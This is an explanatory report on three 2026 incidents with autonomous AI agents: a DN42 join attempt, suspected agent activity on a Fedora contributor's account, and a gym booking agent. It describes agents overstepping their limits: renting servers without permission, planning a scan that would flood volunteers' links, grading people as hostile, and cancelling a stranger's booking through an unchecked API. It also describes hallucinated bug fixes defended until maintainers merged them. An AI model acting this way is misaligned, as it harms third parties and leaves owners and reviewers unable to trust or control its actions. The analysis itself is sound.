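The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, which use BGP (Border Gateway Protocol) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. BGP is hard to practise on the internet itself because a mistake can cut off other people's customers, so DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) provides a place to do it. Participants link their home routers and rented servers through tunnels, which are private connections over the ordinary internet, and run BGP among themselves. According to its home page, DN42 has more than 1,500 networks, run by volunteers with no central authority.

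A newcomer joins dn42 by submitting a pull request that adds a few text files to a shared registry. The files list a contact person, a network number and a range of addresses. dn42's *Getting Started* describes each file and supplies scripts for checking them. The newcomer then has to find other participants willing to connect.

On the morning of 9 May, the agent instead opened an issue, a public request on the registry's website. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join and "create an index of the network". It asked an administrator to create the files, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories (git is the system that stores the registry). It also mentioned a deadline, saying that its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, would expire the following week.

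The volunteers told the agent to read the guide and closed the issue. When it replied that it couldn't write code without its owner's explicit permission, they told it to ask. The owner said yes, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that its writer based on Lan Tian's account and drafted with AI assistance. The agent filed a pull request later that day.

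The reason for the refusal was similar to matplotlib's reason for keeping its easy tasks for beginners. Filling in the registry is part of how people learn from DN42, so nobody would benefit if an administrator did it for an agent. But the volunteers had not turned away all agents. About two months earlier, another agent had submitted a correct pull request on its owner's instructions, though its network never appeared in DN42's routing table. "This one didn't even try," a participant called gtsiam wrote of JertLinc's agent in Lan Tian's chat logs.

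### A scan that could not finish

A network scan sends small packets to many addresses to find out which machines answer and what services they offer. Lan Tian writes that scans are fairly common in DN42 and that many participants don't object to them, since a scan from outside can reveal a badly configured firewall. By custom, people who run scans announce them on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable speed. DN42's *Policies* calls the announcement and the opt-out "rules of politeness" and says there is no technical way to enforce them.

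In its pull request, the agent proposed to scan all of fd00::/8, the IPv6 block from which DN42 participants take their addresses, once an hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. It claimed that this speed would let it finish quickly, "ensuring my data gathering remains unobtrusive".

The block holds 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. The smallest range that a participant can announce on the network contains 2^64 of them. At 100 gigabits per second, a scanner can send roughly 150 million of the smallest packets each second, so trying every address in one such range would take about 4,000 years. A volunteer called burble made a rougher estimate in the chat, on the order of a thousand years. The block contains about 72 quadrillion such ranges, so no amount of hardware would have made an hourly scan possible.

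By contrast, DN42 has only 262,144 addresses under the older IPv4 protocol. Sending one packet to each takes a couple of seconds on an ordinary 100-megabit connection. A sensible IPv6 scan would start from the registry, which lists the ranges people have taken. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports a community estimate that a rented $5-a-month server could have handled the job.

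The planned speed would also have been harmful. Many participants have connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, and the agent proposed to send 100 to 1,000 times as much traffic as one of those links can carry. All of it would have had to pass through the few volunteers who agreed to connect to the agent. Repeating the scan every hour would have kept the volunteers' links full almost permanently.

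None of this happened, apparently, because nobody merged the pull request. When JertLinc stopped the agent the next day, they were still asking the volunteers to accept the pull request.

### The helper in the chat and the page about participants

The agent also started a helper agent, which joined DN42's chat channel. According to an apparently machine-written Korean-language summary of Lan Tian's article, the helper repeatedly told the channel that data collection would continue. When participants typed "OPT-OUT-EVERYONE", it refused, saying that each person had to opt out individually.

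The helper followed the local custom of offering an opt-out, but only in a narrow sense. Most of the people present did not want the scan at all, and the helper left them the work of opting out. A human newcomer who met this much opposition in a chat room would probably have postponed the scan.

The agent then built a web page that, according to the same summary, sorted the people in the channel into cooperative and hostile. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531* connects the page with the opt-out procedure, which had turned into a search for users in the chat. That is plausible, since a list of who has opted out is already a list of people, and a model that keeps one may start adding remarks. An "index of the network" would ordinarily list its machines and services rather than its users.

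The volunteers had meanwhile begun to play with the agent. They asked it to calculate how long its scan of the IPv6 block would take. It produced a guide to determining one's "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level", based on a review of the chat. A volunteer may well have suggested the idea, since Lan Tian puts the colours under the heading "Having Fun With The Agent", though one Hacker News reader thought the model had hallucinated them.

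They also sent it to a tarpit, a website that generates endless nonsense to trap programs that collect text. burble had disguised this one as a blog. The agent reported that the page contained only "an enumeration of random words" and no feedback it could act on, but it went on treating the other odd requests as part of the job.

### How the bill reached $6,531.30

The agent decided that the scan needed five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers. Each has 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, or 112.5 gigabits per second in total. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. InfoQ quotes its aim as scanning "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". That spare capacity, which a business might want for a website that must never go down, was useless for a hobbyist's index because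 the scan could simply start again later if a server failed.

The agent rented all this before it had permission to join. It then used its own spending to hurry the volunteers, telling them more than once that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

Large servers explain only part of the bill. The $6,531.30 charge averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. If only the original five servers had been running, each would have cost about $54 an hour, far more than such a machine normally costs to rent. JertLinc later attributed the rest of the bill to the agent repeatedly deploying the same CloudFormation template.

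CloudFormation is the AWS service that sets up a group of servers and other resources from one text file, called a template. The same template can be used to update an existing group or create a new one. The agent evidently created a new group, so AWS built everything a second time and left the first group running. The template does not check what a failed deployment left behind, which an engineer would normally do before retrying.

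Each set of duplicate servers raises the hourly cost. If, for illustration, the agent had deployed the template every four hours and each attempt had left five more servers running, there would be 30 servers by the end of the day. AWS would charge for 420 hours of server time, compared with 120 for the original five, and more than a quarter of the total would come from the last four hours. A DN42 participant called moohric later complained about "30 aws servers", which would be six copies of the original group, though that may have been a loose figure.

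JertLinc found out from their credit card. InfoQ explains that AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours old, and that spending alerts use the same data. The $50 alarm that *An AI Agent Burned $6,531* recommends might therefore have gone off after most of the money was spent. AWS's activity log, however, records the launch of a server within minutes. Better still, an owner can set a rule that forbids large servers. "An agent that can only launch small instances caps its own damage," wrote Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ. Under such a rule, AWS would have refused to launch the first m8g.12xlarge.

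Runaway spending by agents is usually slower, and the owner pays for too many tokens over time. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions users in China who faced unexpected costs because their agents ran continuously. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that agents can need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot exchange. An executive named Jenkins told the magazine that "a lot of times it's the agent's own mistakes that's burning your money."

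A token limit would have helped JertLinc only a little, because their agent could also rent servers. The limit would have stopped the agent, but the servers would have kept costing money until somebody deleted them.

### How much the volunteers added

The volunteers ran up some of the cost on purpose. Lan Tian writes that after the agent had shown "its malicious intent", the channel silently agreed "to waste the AI agent's tokens, as well as the cost of AWS resources". One heading in the article is "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic"; AWS charges by volume for egress, the data leaving its network.

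Most of the busywork probably added little to the AWS bill directly. Calculating the length of an impossible scan or reading a fake blog uses tokens, which JertLinc would normally have paid the model's provider for separately. The egress traffic would have added to the AWS bill, but JertLinc blamed the duplicated servers and load balancers. JertLinc wanted other people to pay, and so had a strong reason to say so if the volunteers had caused a large part of the bill.

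They could also have raised the bill indirectly. The agent's servers stayed on while it answered questions about its plan. If it changed the plan in response to an objection and deployed the template again, the objection would have led to another set of servers, though there is no evidence that this prompted the repeated deployments. If the duplicates were building up, a delay of a few hours late in the day would have cost much more than the same delay at the start.

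A quick, polite refusal probably wouldn't have saved JertLinc much money. The volunteers had closed the first issue quickly, and the agent came back the same day with a bigger proposal. It had rented the servers without waiting for an answer, so another refusal might have left them running until the card was charged. A plain instruction to delete the servers could have helped, as could a message to JertLinc if anyone could find an address.

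Lan Tian's word "malicious" seems too strong for a plan that came mainly from ignorance. At least one volunteer had also thought of stalling before the plan was public. At 13:08 on 9 May, burble wrote that if a pull request ever came, "I may just set it to 'Consensus Needed' for the lolz". Still, the volunteers had no duty to protect a stranger's credit card, and the agent was threatening to flood their connections. They knew somebody was paying for the servers, and some of them enjoyed it, but JertLinc had given the agent the means to rent the servers.

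### What JertLinc had ordered, and the request for donations

JertLinc's instructions to the agent have not been published in full. A section of Lan Tian's article tries to deduce what JertLinc and the agent intended, and the main evidence is the agent's first message. If that message was accurate, JertLinc told the agent to join DN42 and index it within about a week, and gave it an AWS key to do so. InfoQ says the key gave full access to the account. In that case, JertLinc had asked for both the pull request and some kind of scan.

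Nobody has suggested that JertLinc asked for the duplicate servers. They were a costly mistake but affected nobody else, so they do not count as a public action. The page about participants does count, and is best described as an unforeseen act, since indexing a network doesn't normally include grading the people who run it. The scan's excessive speed is harder to classify, because JertLinc wanted a scan and set a deadline but may not have known what speed was reasonable.

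*An AI Agent Burned $6,531* argues that the agent followed its instructions exactly, and that models always choose the most expensive defensible reading of a goal because training rewards it. The second claim goes well beyond this case. The agents that Shapira and colleagues left alone for two weeks mostly came back to ask for more detailed instructions. A rule required JertLinc's agent to ask before writing to a git repository, where a mistake would have been easy to undo, and it did. Apparently no rule required it to ask before renting servers.

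After about 24 hours, JertLinc shut the agent down and explained in a comment on the pull request that it was too expensive and had put "much charges on card". They asked the volunteers to merge the pull request anyway, and promised a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a limit of 100 megabits per second. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531* calls this the wrong lesson because it leaves out human supervision. But a restricted key is much like the remedy Schmidt recommends, and it works even when the owner is asleep. The speed limit was less well chosen, since 100 megabits per second is still enough to fill the slowest participants' connections.

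According to Kelly, an email to DN42's mailing list about an hour later reported the bill and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The volunteers refused, and moohric replied that DN42 was "not a foundation with millions of usd to spare". JertLinc argued that they were due a refund because "the mistake was from AI agent not from Human". A commenter on Hacker News wondered whether JertLinc felt entitled to the money, really thought an agent could bear responsibility, or didn't understand that DN42, AWS and the company behind the model were separate organisations. The last possibility would explain why JertLinc asked DN42 for a refund. JertLinc eventually dropped the request and left the chat.

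According to JertLinc, AWS later reduced the charge by 71%, to $1,894, so "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title looks like an exaggeration. InfoQ quotes JertLinc as concluding that "next time a better agent is needed".

Some readers doubted the whole story. One on Hacker News could not tell whether it was real or "an extraordinary piece of performance art", and another suspected that an agent had also written the messages signed by the owner. On the first morning, before anyone had mentioned a bill, a participant called Aerath wrote that the request did not sound much like an agent and that the deadline "rings my scam bell". The appeal for cryptocurrency the next day fits that suspicion, and the figure of $6,531.30 comes from the person who was asking for the money. But a scam like this would have taken a lot of work to get money from a few hobbyists, and a scammer would have had little reason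 to report afterwards that they no longer owed most of the bill. It seems more likely that an inexperienced owner did get a large bill, though its exact size is uncertain.

DN42's participants banned the agent. InfoQ reports that they also adopted a rule in the chat that only real people can take part. The joining guide, which a volunteer last edited on 25 July, doesn't mention this rule, so an agent that reads the guide before applying would not learn of the rule from it.

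## Agent activity on a Fedora contributor's account, May 2026

In May 2026, volunteers at Fedora, a free version of the Linux operating system, found what looked like an unsupervised agent working under a long-standing contributor's name. The account holder denied involvement and said that someone had stolen the login. JertLinc, by contrast, never disputed owning the agent that tried to scan DN42 earlier that month.

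According to AI Beat (2026), Yanko Kaneti noticed odd changes in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker, and raised them in a chat channel. Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality team went through the account's history. On 27 May he wrote to the account holder and copied two public lists. Joe Brockmeier's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) covered the case two weeks later on the Linux news site LWN. The best evidence is the bug reports and Williamson's messages on the Fedora mailing list.

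### What Williamson found

Whoever or whatever was using the account had assigned dozens of bugs to it. In Fedora, the assignee should be someone who can put a fix into the affected package. Williamson found no evidence that the account holder maintained any of these packages.

The account also closed bug reports too early. Fedora packages software that other projects write, so a fix has to get into the original project and then into Fedora. The account closed reports once it had sent a patch to the original project or that project had accepted one, while Fedora's users still had the bug.

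The agent closed other bug reports as "not a bug", with comments that Williamson thought clearly came from a language model. Some comments only restated the reporter's description. In another, the agent attributed a fault to firmware, the software built into a computer's hardware, and recommended installing a driver, a step Williamson called difficult and potentially problematic. He also found incorrect patches, defended with "LLM-generated justifications that eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

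The account first assigned a bug to itself on 12 May, and its regular activity lasted about two weeks from then. AI Beat's figure of about seven weeks makes the activity sound more sustained than it was, because it counts from 7 April, when the account changed the severity and priority of a bug for no obvious reason. The 7 April date is uncertain, because Williamson also wrote that the last activity before 27 April was in January. One of the two dates is probably a mistake.

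Two GitHub accounts that Williamson linked to the activity sent patches to other projects. AI Beat lists five projects: Fedora's installer Anaconda, the image viewer Gwenview, the audio program EasyEffects, a tool for building openSUSE packages, and LXQt-PolicyKit, which handles administrator permissions on a desktop. Some of the projects accepted the patches.

### One change, from bug report to removal

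On 20 May, the owner of an Asus laptop could not install Fedora 44. The installer failed with the error "Cannot allocate memory" when it tried to add Fedora to the boot menu (harryfrecker, 2026, *efibootmgr*). About 17 hours later, the suspicious account replied that it had proposed a fix in Anaconda pull request 7074.

The fix concerned split_lock_detect, a setting for how Linux reacts to a certain slow kind of memory access. The pull request presented the fix as a way to avoid a crash, but the change only made the installer keep the setting for the new system if the user had typed it at the start. It could not have helped someone whose installation never finished.

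That evening the laptop's owner tried turning the setting off. A second report, harryfrecker's *Installation of the system failed* (2026), says that the installation failed again with a different error and that the machine had not crashed. The explanation behind the pull request therefore failed its first test within a day.

The Anaconda team merged the change before 26 May, when it released version 45.5 with that pull request and another from the same source. On the same day a developer, Katerina Koukiou, marked the second report as a duplicate of the first. She also merged in two other people's reports, including one from rcall1776 (2026), also titled *Installation of the system failed*, which had no log file. Williamson warned her that the same error might have different causes on different machines. She might have merged the reports even if the agent had not been involved, but they now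 all pointed to a bug report with a made-up explanation.

On 27 May Williamson told the laptop's owner that the fix was an AI hallucination and apologised. By then the owner had managed to install Fedora by deleting the laptop's secure boot keys, which control what software may start the machine. The owner still thought split_lock_detect had played a part, because the error message had changed along with the setting. Williamson explained that the message depended on whether the boot menu already contained an entry called "Fedora", and the owner agreed that this made sense. Without that exchange, the bug report would have ended with a user's test appearing to support a cause the AI had invented.

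Two other people on the Fedora mailing list urged the Anaconda team to remove the change. One of them, Eric Sandeen, had looked at the Linux code and could not tell where the claim about a crash came from. On 28 May, Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team announced that they had removed it. Mattia Verga then asked whether it had been in any release. Kolman found both pull requests in 45.5 and suggested withdrawing that build. Tutorial of Life (2026), a personal blog, dates the corrected version, 45.6, to 2 June.

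The change probably did no damage. It had no effect unless someone typed the setting. Fedora 44 used installer version 44.30, so version 45.5 was presumably meant for the next Fedora release, which was still in development.

### Why it got past review

Brockmeier traced the account's Bugzilla activity back to at least 2016 and its part in discussions to 2018, long before anyone could have run an agent like this. The account had permission to reassign and close other people's bugs, and because its name was familiar, people had little reason to check each change.

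This history probably helped the Anaconda patch less, since the patch came from a separate GitHub account. Kolman wrote that the reviewers had at first seen "a new eager contributor" and spent a lot of time on the pull requests. He recalled that the replies began to seem a bit odd but stayed plausible, with "no arguing or ignoring our questions". His account differs from Williamson's description of an overwhelmed maintainer, though polite answers can wear a reviewer down too. The agent's polite replies also worked better than the matplotlib agent's behavior, which was the opposite.

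When a contributor answers questions quickly and relevantly, reviewers can normally infer that they understand their patch, because people who don't tend to go quiet or get muddled. A language model can produce such answers without that understanding. The Context (2026) adds that sending a patch back for more work puts pressure on human contributors, who have limited time and a reputation to lose, but not on an agent that can write rebuttals indefinitely. At some point, merging a small, harmless-looking change takes less effort than continuing to discuss it.

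### The denial

Williamson's first message was friendly. He assumed that the account holder was running an agent and thought it was great that they were trying to fix things, but asked them to make the system "substantially less autonomous". He said a person who understood the subject should review its work before it reassigned bugs, changed their status or gave confident advice.

Less than an hour and a half later, he told the list that the account holder had replied privately that someone else had used their credentials. A public reply under the account holder's name repeated this and said the writer had regained access to the Fedora and GitHub accounts that evening. It named an "official" GitHub account and proposed a code word to mark anything the writer had personally verified. Because the code word was posted on a public list, anyone could use it, including a thief who still controlled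 the email address.

The reply made Williamson more suspicious. The "official" GitHub account was an hour old. The recent emails did not read like the account holder's earlier ones, and their technical headers were different. He suspected that a language model had written or helped write them. He saw three possibilities: the account holder was telling the truth, the account holder had controlled the agent all along, or a thief was still writing under the account holder's name. He said he did not know which was true and did not feel qualified to determine it.

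His observations are inconclusive. A new mail program changes the headers, and many honest people let a chatbot write a difficult email, especially in a second language. Someone who had just lost control of a GitHub account might well open a new one. It's FOSS nevertheless reported as fact that the agent had used a "hijacked contributor account". Brockmeier was more careful and described the public reply as "ostensibly" from the account holder.

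### Who or what was acting

Fedora could establish which account had made each change in Bugzilla and when, and that at least one of the patches was based on an invented explanation. Williamson worked from the account's visible activity, which doesn't show who was logged in. Some of the activity on GitHub has also become harder to trace because one of the two accounts no longer exists, and GitHub now attributes its comments to "ghost", the placeholder for every deleted user.

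The work looks most like that of a hobbyist's agent given a brief such as "fix Fedora bugs". The agent picked reports from all over the system, sent patches to an image viewer and an audio program, and credited the bugs to its owner's account. Williamson found nothing "outright *malicious*" in what he had reviewed. An owner who had let the agent run unattended for two weeks would also have an obvious reason to deny having done so once people on a public list were discussing the results.

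If the agent belonged to a thief, that would explain the denial and the second GitHub account, whose name did not resemble the account holder's. Kolman pointed out that the early stage of a serious attack could look very similar, and compared the case with xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts how an attacker calling himself Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz for over two years, became a maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in the code. Kolman did not claim that this had happened at Fedora, but one commenter on Hacker News called the episode an early experiment in such an attack and described the agent's obedience as "the exact opposite of running amok".

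The installer and the permissions tool would be good targets for an attacker. But someone trying to build trust quietly would hardly reassign dozens of bugs in other people's packages, which is what exposed the account. Sending the Anaconda patches from a GitHub account that looked new would also waste much of the value of stealing an established identity, though a careless thief might have done both.

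The account may not have been run by an agent, since a person who pasted bug reports into a chatbot and posted the answers would have left much the same record. On 21 May, for example, the account marked one report as a duplicate and announced the Anaconda fix 22 minutes later, which a person could easily manage. Someone with spare time could also handle dozens of bugs in two weeks. For the matplotlib agent, Shambaugh had 59 hours of unbroken activity to rule out a human at the keyboard, but nobody has published a comparable analysis of the Fedora account. The mistakes suggest that nobody was reading the output carefully, which could also be true of a person using a chatbot.

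An agent run by the account holder seems the most likely of these explanations, mainly because the work was so aimless and conspicuous. But the evidence is far too weak to accuse the account holder of lying.

If the denial is true, the agent's owner was the thief, and the agent may have done just what the thief wanted, so this would not be a case of an agent acting against its owner's intent. The case is hardly stronger if the denial is false, because reassigning bugs, closing them and arguing for patches could all fall within an instruction to fix Fedora's bugs. There is no record of what the instruction was, and an owner who denies that the agent was theirs doesn't have to describe one. The owner of the matplotlib agent and Bryan Jacobs, who ran the Wikipedia agent, at least described what they had asked for, so others could compare their accounts with what the agents did.

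Using a person's account makes this worse. MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist had their own accounts, so it was natural to ask who owned them. At Fedora, every action appeared under the name of a real contributor, who will be blamed unless they can show that someone else was logged in, which few people could do.

### What Fedora did

Williamson corrected the affected bugs, added warnings to the related pull requests elsewhere ("the whole situation is extremely fishy"), and said he would report the linked accounts to GitHub. Kevin Fenzi removed the contributor's account from its groups, which should stop it from reassigning or closing bugs. These steps made sense whoever was responsible, though if the account had been stolen, an innocent contributor lost their permissions.

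On 11 June Daniel Berrangé wrote on Fedora's list that, if the account had indeed been stolen, it was embarrassing that Fedora still let contributors log in with only a password. He wanted to require two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Fedora had last discussed this after the xz attack two years earlier, and he recalled that the discussion produced only a weak recommendation. Michael Catanzaro replied that Fedora's tools were not ready and that people who got into trouble would need an administrator to turn two-factor authentication off. Williamson wanted to require it even if the experience was bad, starting with the "proven packagers", who have especially broad access to Fedora's packages. That day's messages did not settle the matter.

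Fabio Valentini pointed out that the activity had taken place on Bugzilla and GitHub, which use separate logins from Fedora's own accounts. He was not sure that Bugzilla's ordinary login supported a second factor. The proposed rule might therefore not have prevented the activity even if someone had stolen the contributor's login, and it would not stop contributors from giving agents their own logins.

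Outside the list, commenters on LWN and Hacker News disagreed about whether projects should bar agents or review everyone's work more strictly. Supporters of a ban argued that an agent has no reputation to lose, so it cannot earn trust. The Context, which follows the debate, reports that even alx.manpages, a commenter with such a ban, thought it worked because contributions "stay at a level where I have time to talk at length".

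A ban, or a rule like matplotlib's that a person must show they understand the change, would give a tired reviewer grounds to stop arguing. But somebody has to notice the agent first, and the Anaconda reviewers took this one for a beginner. Stricter review doesn't depend on spotting an agent, though it takes more time from the same few volunteers and makes it harder for real beginners to contribute. For pull request 7074, it would have been enough to make one fairly quick check by asking the person who reported the bug whether the proposed explanation was correct. The laptop's owner had already tested the explanation, and the result had been in Bugzilla for almost five days when Anaconda 45.5 came out.

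## The gym booking agent and later cases, August to December 2026

On 10 August 2026, ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that an OpenClaw agent had removed a stranger from a waiting list after its owner asked it to book a gym class. The owner, whom ABC called only Andrew, described his requests himself, whereas nobody outside the account in the Fedora case knows what its owner had asked for.

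The incident is probably older than the news report. The AI Incident Database dates it to 30 April (Incident 1642), which would put it before the DN42 scan and most of the Fedora activity. The database and Willison (2026) both identify the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the exact model had not been specified.

### The conversation

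ABC published parts of the chat, and other outlets repeated them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, reproduces the passage that describes the main steps. Together the accounts give this order:

1. Andrew asked the agent to book him into one of his gym's popular morning classes. He had been sitting on the couch and thinking that booking was a chore.
2. Minutes later, the agent reported that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. ABC's article gave the margin as months in one place and several weeks in another.
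3. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week. He asked if it was possible to move him to the top.
4. The agent replied that the software did not check who was cancelling a booking. It had tried this on the first person on the waiting list, it wrote, and the cancellation had worked. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."
5. Andrew, alarmed, asked it to undo this.
6. The agent answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back", and gave a technical explanation.

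Andrew sent nothing between the third and fourth steps. He learned from the same message that the agent could remove people and that it had already removed someone, so he had no chance to say no.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent kicked a participant out of the class. But according to the agent's own message, the stranger lost a place on the waiting list. This is a smaller loss than a place in the class, although the first person in line had the best chance of getting in.

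### The missing check

When a gym member clicks "cancel" on a booking site, the page sends a message to the server that stores the bookings. The server's API (application programming interface) is the set of messages it accepts. An agent can send these messages itself, without using the page.

When a server receives a request to cancel booking 512, it should check who is logged in and whether the booking belongs to that person. According to Men's Fitness, the gym's software checked permission when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled. If so, a member could cancel someone else's booking.

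The same gap explains why the agent could not undo the removal. The agent needed no permission to remove the stranger, but restoring them meant joining the list in their name, and the software checked permission for that. The stranger could rejoin only at the back of the list.

The early bookings may have had a similar cause. Commenters on Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* guessed that the web page offered only the permitted dates but the server accepted any date. The software company has not confirmed this.

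Some of those readers blamed the developers and thought "hack" was too strong a word for using a server that accepted the request. One replied that it is still wrong to walk past a "keep out" sign through an unlocked door. The agent's message supports the second view because it described the missing authorisation check as a fault, so the agent had not mistaken cancelling other people's bookings for a normal feature.

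Steinberger called the case "pretty fun" and said it could have happened with any harness (a program that connects a model to tools). That is true of any harness that lets a model send web requests freely, but a harness can also hold a request until the owner approves it. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that OpenClaw lacks strong guardrails. Steinberger also said the leading companies' latest models would usually refuse to do this. That may be right, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discussed the gym story alongside a series of disclosures that companies' own test agents had entered outside systems.

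### A question taken as permission

The accounts differ on how Andrew phrased his second request. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Andrew asked whether a move to the top was possible. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked the agent to see if there was a way, and Axios reports that he asked it to move him up. The wording matters because the first version is a question and the last is an order, but these accounts quote only the agent's replies.

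If Andrew did ask a question, the agent could have told him that the software seemed to let anyone cancel other people's places, asked whether he wanted to report that, and stopped there. But people often phrase requests as questions. Someone who asks an assistant "Can you get me a table for eight o'clock?" expects a table. If the agent was wrong to treat the question as a request, the mistake was a fairly ordinary one.

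The agent's more serious step was removing someone else to move Andrew up. He could have wanted a better place without wanting anyone removed. The agent could have watched for cancellations, looked for another class or drafted a message to the gym. None of these would have guaranteed him a better place, but the agent had no authority over the list.

Several readers thought Andrew had asked the agent to do what it did. One on Slashdot argued that moving up a waiting list means bumping other people, and one on Schneier's blog wondered why he was alarmed when the agent did it. They have a point, since a person can move up only if somebody ahead drops out or loses a place. Andrew had also just learned that the agent could get around the gym's booking limit, so asking whether it could get him to the top of the list was at least careless.

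Another Slashdot reader thought Andrew had asked in good faith, as if he had phoned the gym and said, "is there anything you can do?" The comparison is fair to Andrew, who may have expected the answer to be no. But a receptionist works for the gym and knows which favours it allows, while the agent was working for Andrew and treated whatever the server accepted as an option.

The agent wrote that it had "tested" the cancellation, so another possible explanation is that it was trying to find out whether the server checked who was cancelling a booking. A program has to attempt a cancellation to find this out, and if the check is missing, the booking is lost. A careful security tester would open two accounts and try to cancel one account's booking from the other. The agent instead ran its test on a real person's booking, which the test cancelled.

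The agent also cancelled the place of someone ahead of Andrew, which moved him up. Cancelling the place of someone behind him would have been just as wrong, but it would have shown the same fault in the software without moving him up. The agent then reported his new position as progress. It may have been trying to test the software, move Andrew up or both, and its own explanation isn't enough to determine which.

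Andrew had not forbidden the removal, but there is no sign that he foresaw it, and he tried to reverse it as soon as he knew. The early bookings were closer to what he wanted, because he had asked for a place in a class that was hard to get into. Information Age reports that the agent made these bookings, while Tom's Hardware describes them as an option it offered him. If the agent only offered them, it left the decision to Andrew, as it should have done with the waiting list.

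One Slashdot reader argued that the agent had done exactly what it was told, because nobody had told it not to get around normal practices. Another objected that every simple instruction would then need a list excluding everything except the obvious method. The objection seems right, since Andrew could hardly have thought to forbid canceling other members' reservations when he didn't know the software allowed it. However, a one-line rule to ask before affecting another person would have covered the case.

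### What Andrew did about it

After the attempt to restore the stranger's place failed, Andrew had the agent email the software company to explain the fault. According to Men's Fitness, he approved the email before it went out. He had not had a chance to review the cancellation.

The email could protect other members if the company acted on it, but it did not help the person who had lost their place. The gym's staff might have been able to restore the booking by hand, but it is unclear whether Andrew told them.

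Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes Andrew as saying "I didn't beat myself up about it", though he also called the incident "a warning signal to use it responsibly". He at least treated the way he used the agent as his own concern, whereas JertLinc, the owner in the DN42 case, wanted a refund because the agent had made the mistake. But Andrew's remark doesn't mention the stranger.

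### How good the evidence is

This account comes entirely from what Andrew told ABC and the parts of the chat he chose to show the broadcaster, and the best-known quotation has a gap in the middle. Neither the gym nor the person who lost the place has spoken publicly. The software company has not confirmed the fault. Men's Fitness reports that the company told ABC it did not discuss specific security matters, while Engadget says it had not responded to a request for comment.

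Many people doubted Andrew because he works for an Australian company that sells AI products to other businesses. Information Age quotes the most upvoted comment in a Reddit discussion, which advised taking his claims with "a huge grain of salt". The story makes agents look powerful, but it also shows someone who works with AI losing control of a gym booking agent, which is unlikely to reassure customers.

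He had also written a blog post about the incident, which left out some of the details in ABC's report. He later deleted the post without explaining why, and he declined an interview with the BBC. His account is therefore harder to check, although people have good reason to stop talking when strangers accuse them of a crime.

A reader of Schneier's blog doubted the story on technical grounds, arguing that it could be true only if the gym had exposed its waiting list and let the agent act for anyone without checking. Andrew had described the second fault. The first is plausible because servers often send a web page more information than the page displays.

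The story probably happened roughly as Andrew told it. This kind of fault is common, and it fits the detail that the agent could remove the stranger but not put them back, which someone inventing the story would have had less reason to include. The software company could settle the matter by checking its server logs, which should show who cancelled the reservation and when.

### The official advice

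The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, responded a day after ABC's report. ASD (2026) called the case an example of "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the things that make this more likely. In this case, Andrew's question was ambiguous and the booking server failed to enforce a boundary.

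The note relies on ABC's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. AusCERT's security newsletter, *Week in review* (2026), doesn't independently confirm it either. The newsletter said the incident is believed to be Australia's first known autonomous AI-powered cyber attack.

ASD gave individuals three pieces of advice:

- Use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive.
- Don't give them broad access or broad authority to make decisions.
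- Keep a person involved to review, approve and monitor what they do, particularly when they deal with outside services or other users.

The first would not have warned Andrew, because booking a gym class sounds low-risk. The risk came from how the agent did it. The second might have helped if he had limited the agent to the gym's ordinary booking page, though even a login with limited access let it reach the faulty server. The third fits the case best, because the case involved an outside service and other users.

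This advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Looking up class times and cancelling a stranger's place can both be web requests sent by the same program, so permitting one may permit the other, and an owner who has to approve every request will soon stop reading them. Men's Fitness more narrowly suggests requiring approval before an agent cancels, purchases, sends, deletes or modifies anything that affects someone else. If that rule is only text in the agent's instructions, it works only if the model classifies its "test" as a cancellation. A booking tool with separate commands for looking up and cancelling would be safer, because the software could block every cancellation until the owner approved it.

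Meanwhile, products are making it easier to skip approval. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an incident-monitor entry dated eight days after ASD's note, reports that users can allow Claude to send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without their confirmation. The entry, which has an AI-generated summary, reports no known incidents resulting from this. Owners who turn the setting on give up the check that ASD recommends for this kind of action.

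ASD also advised online service providers to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. These measures would have protected the stranger whatever Andrew did. Shafiabady similarly told Information Age that the "real risk" was fragile infrastructure, and that the AI had only found the weakness faster than a person would.

### Schneier's genie

Schneier had been using hypothetical examples like this in his talks, under the name "AI genies". In the old stories, a genie grants a wish exactly as worded, but in a way that horrifies the person who made it. Here, the owner wanted to be higher on the list, and the agent achieved that at a stranger's expense.

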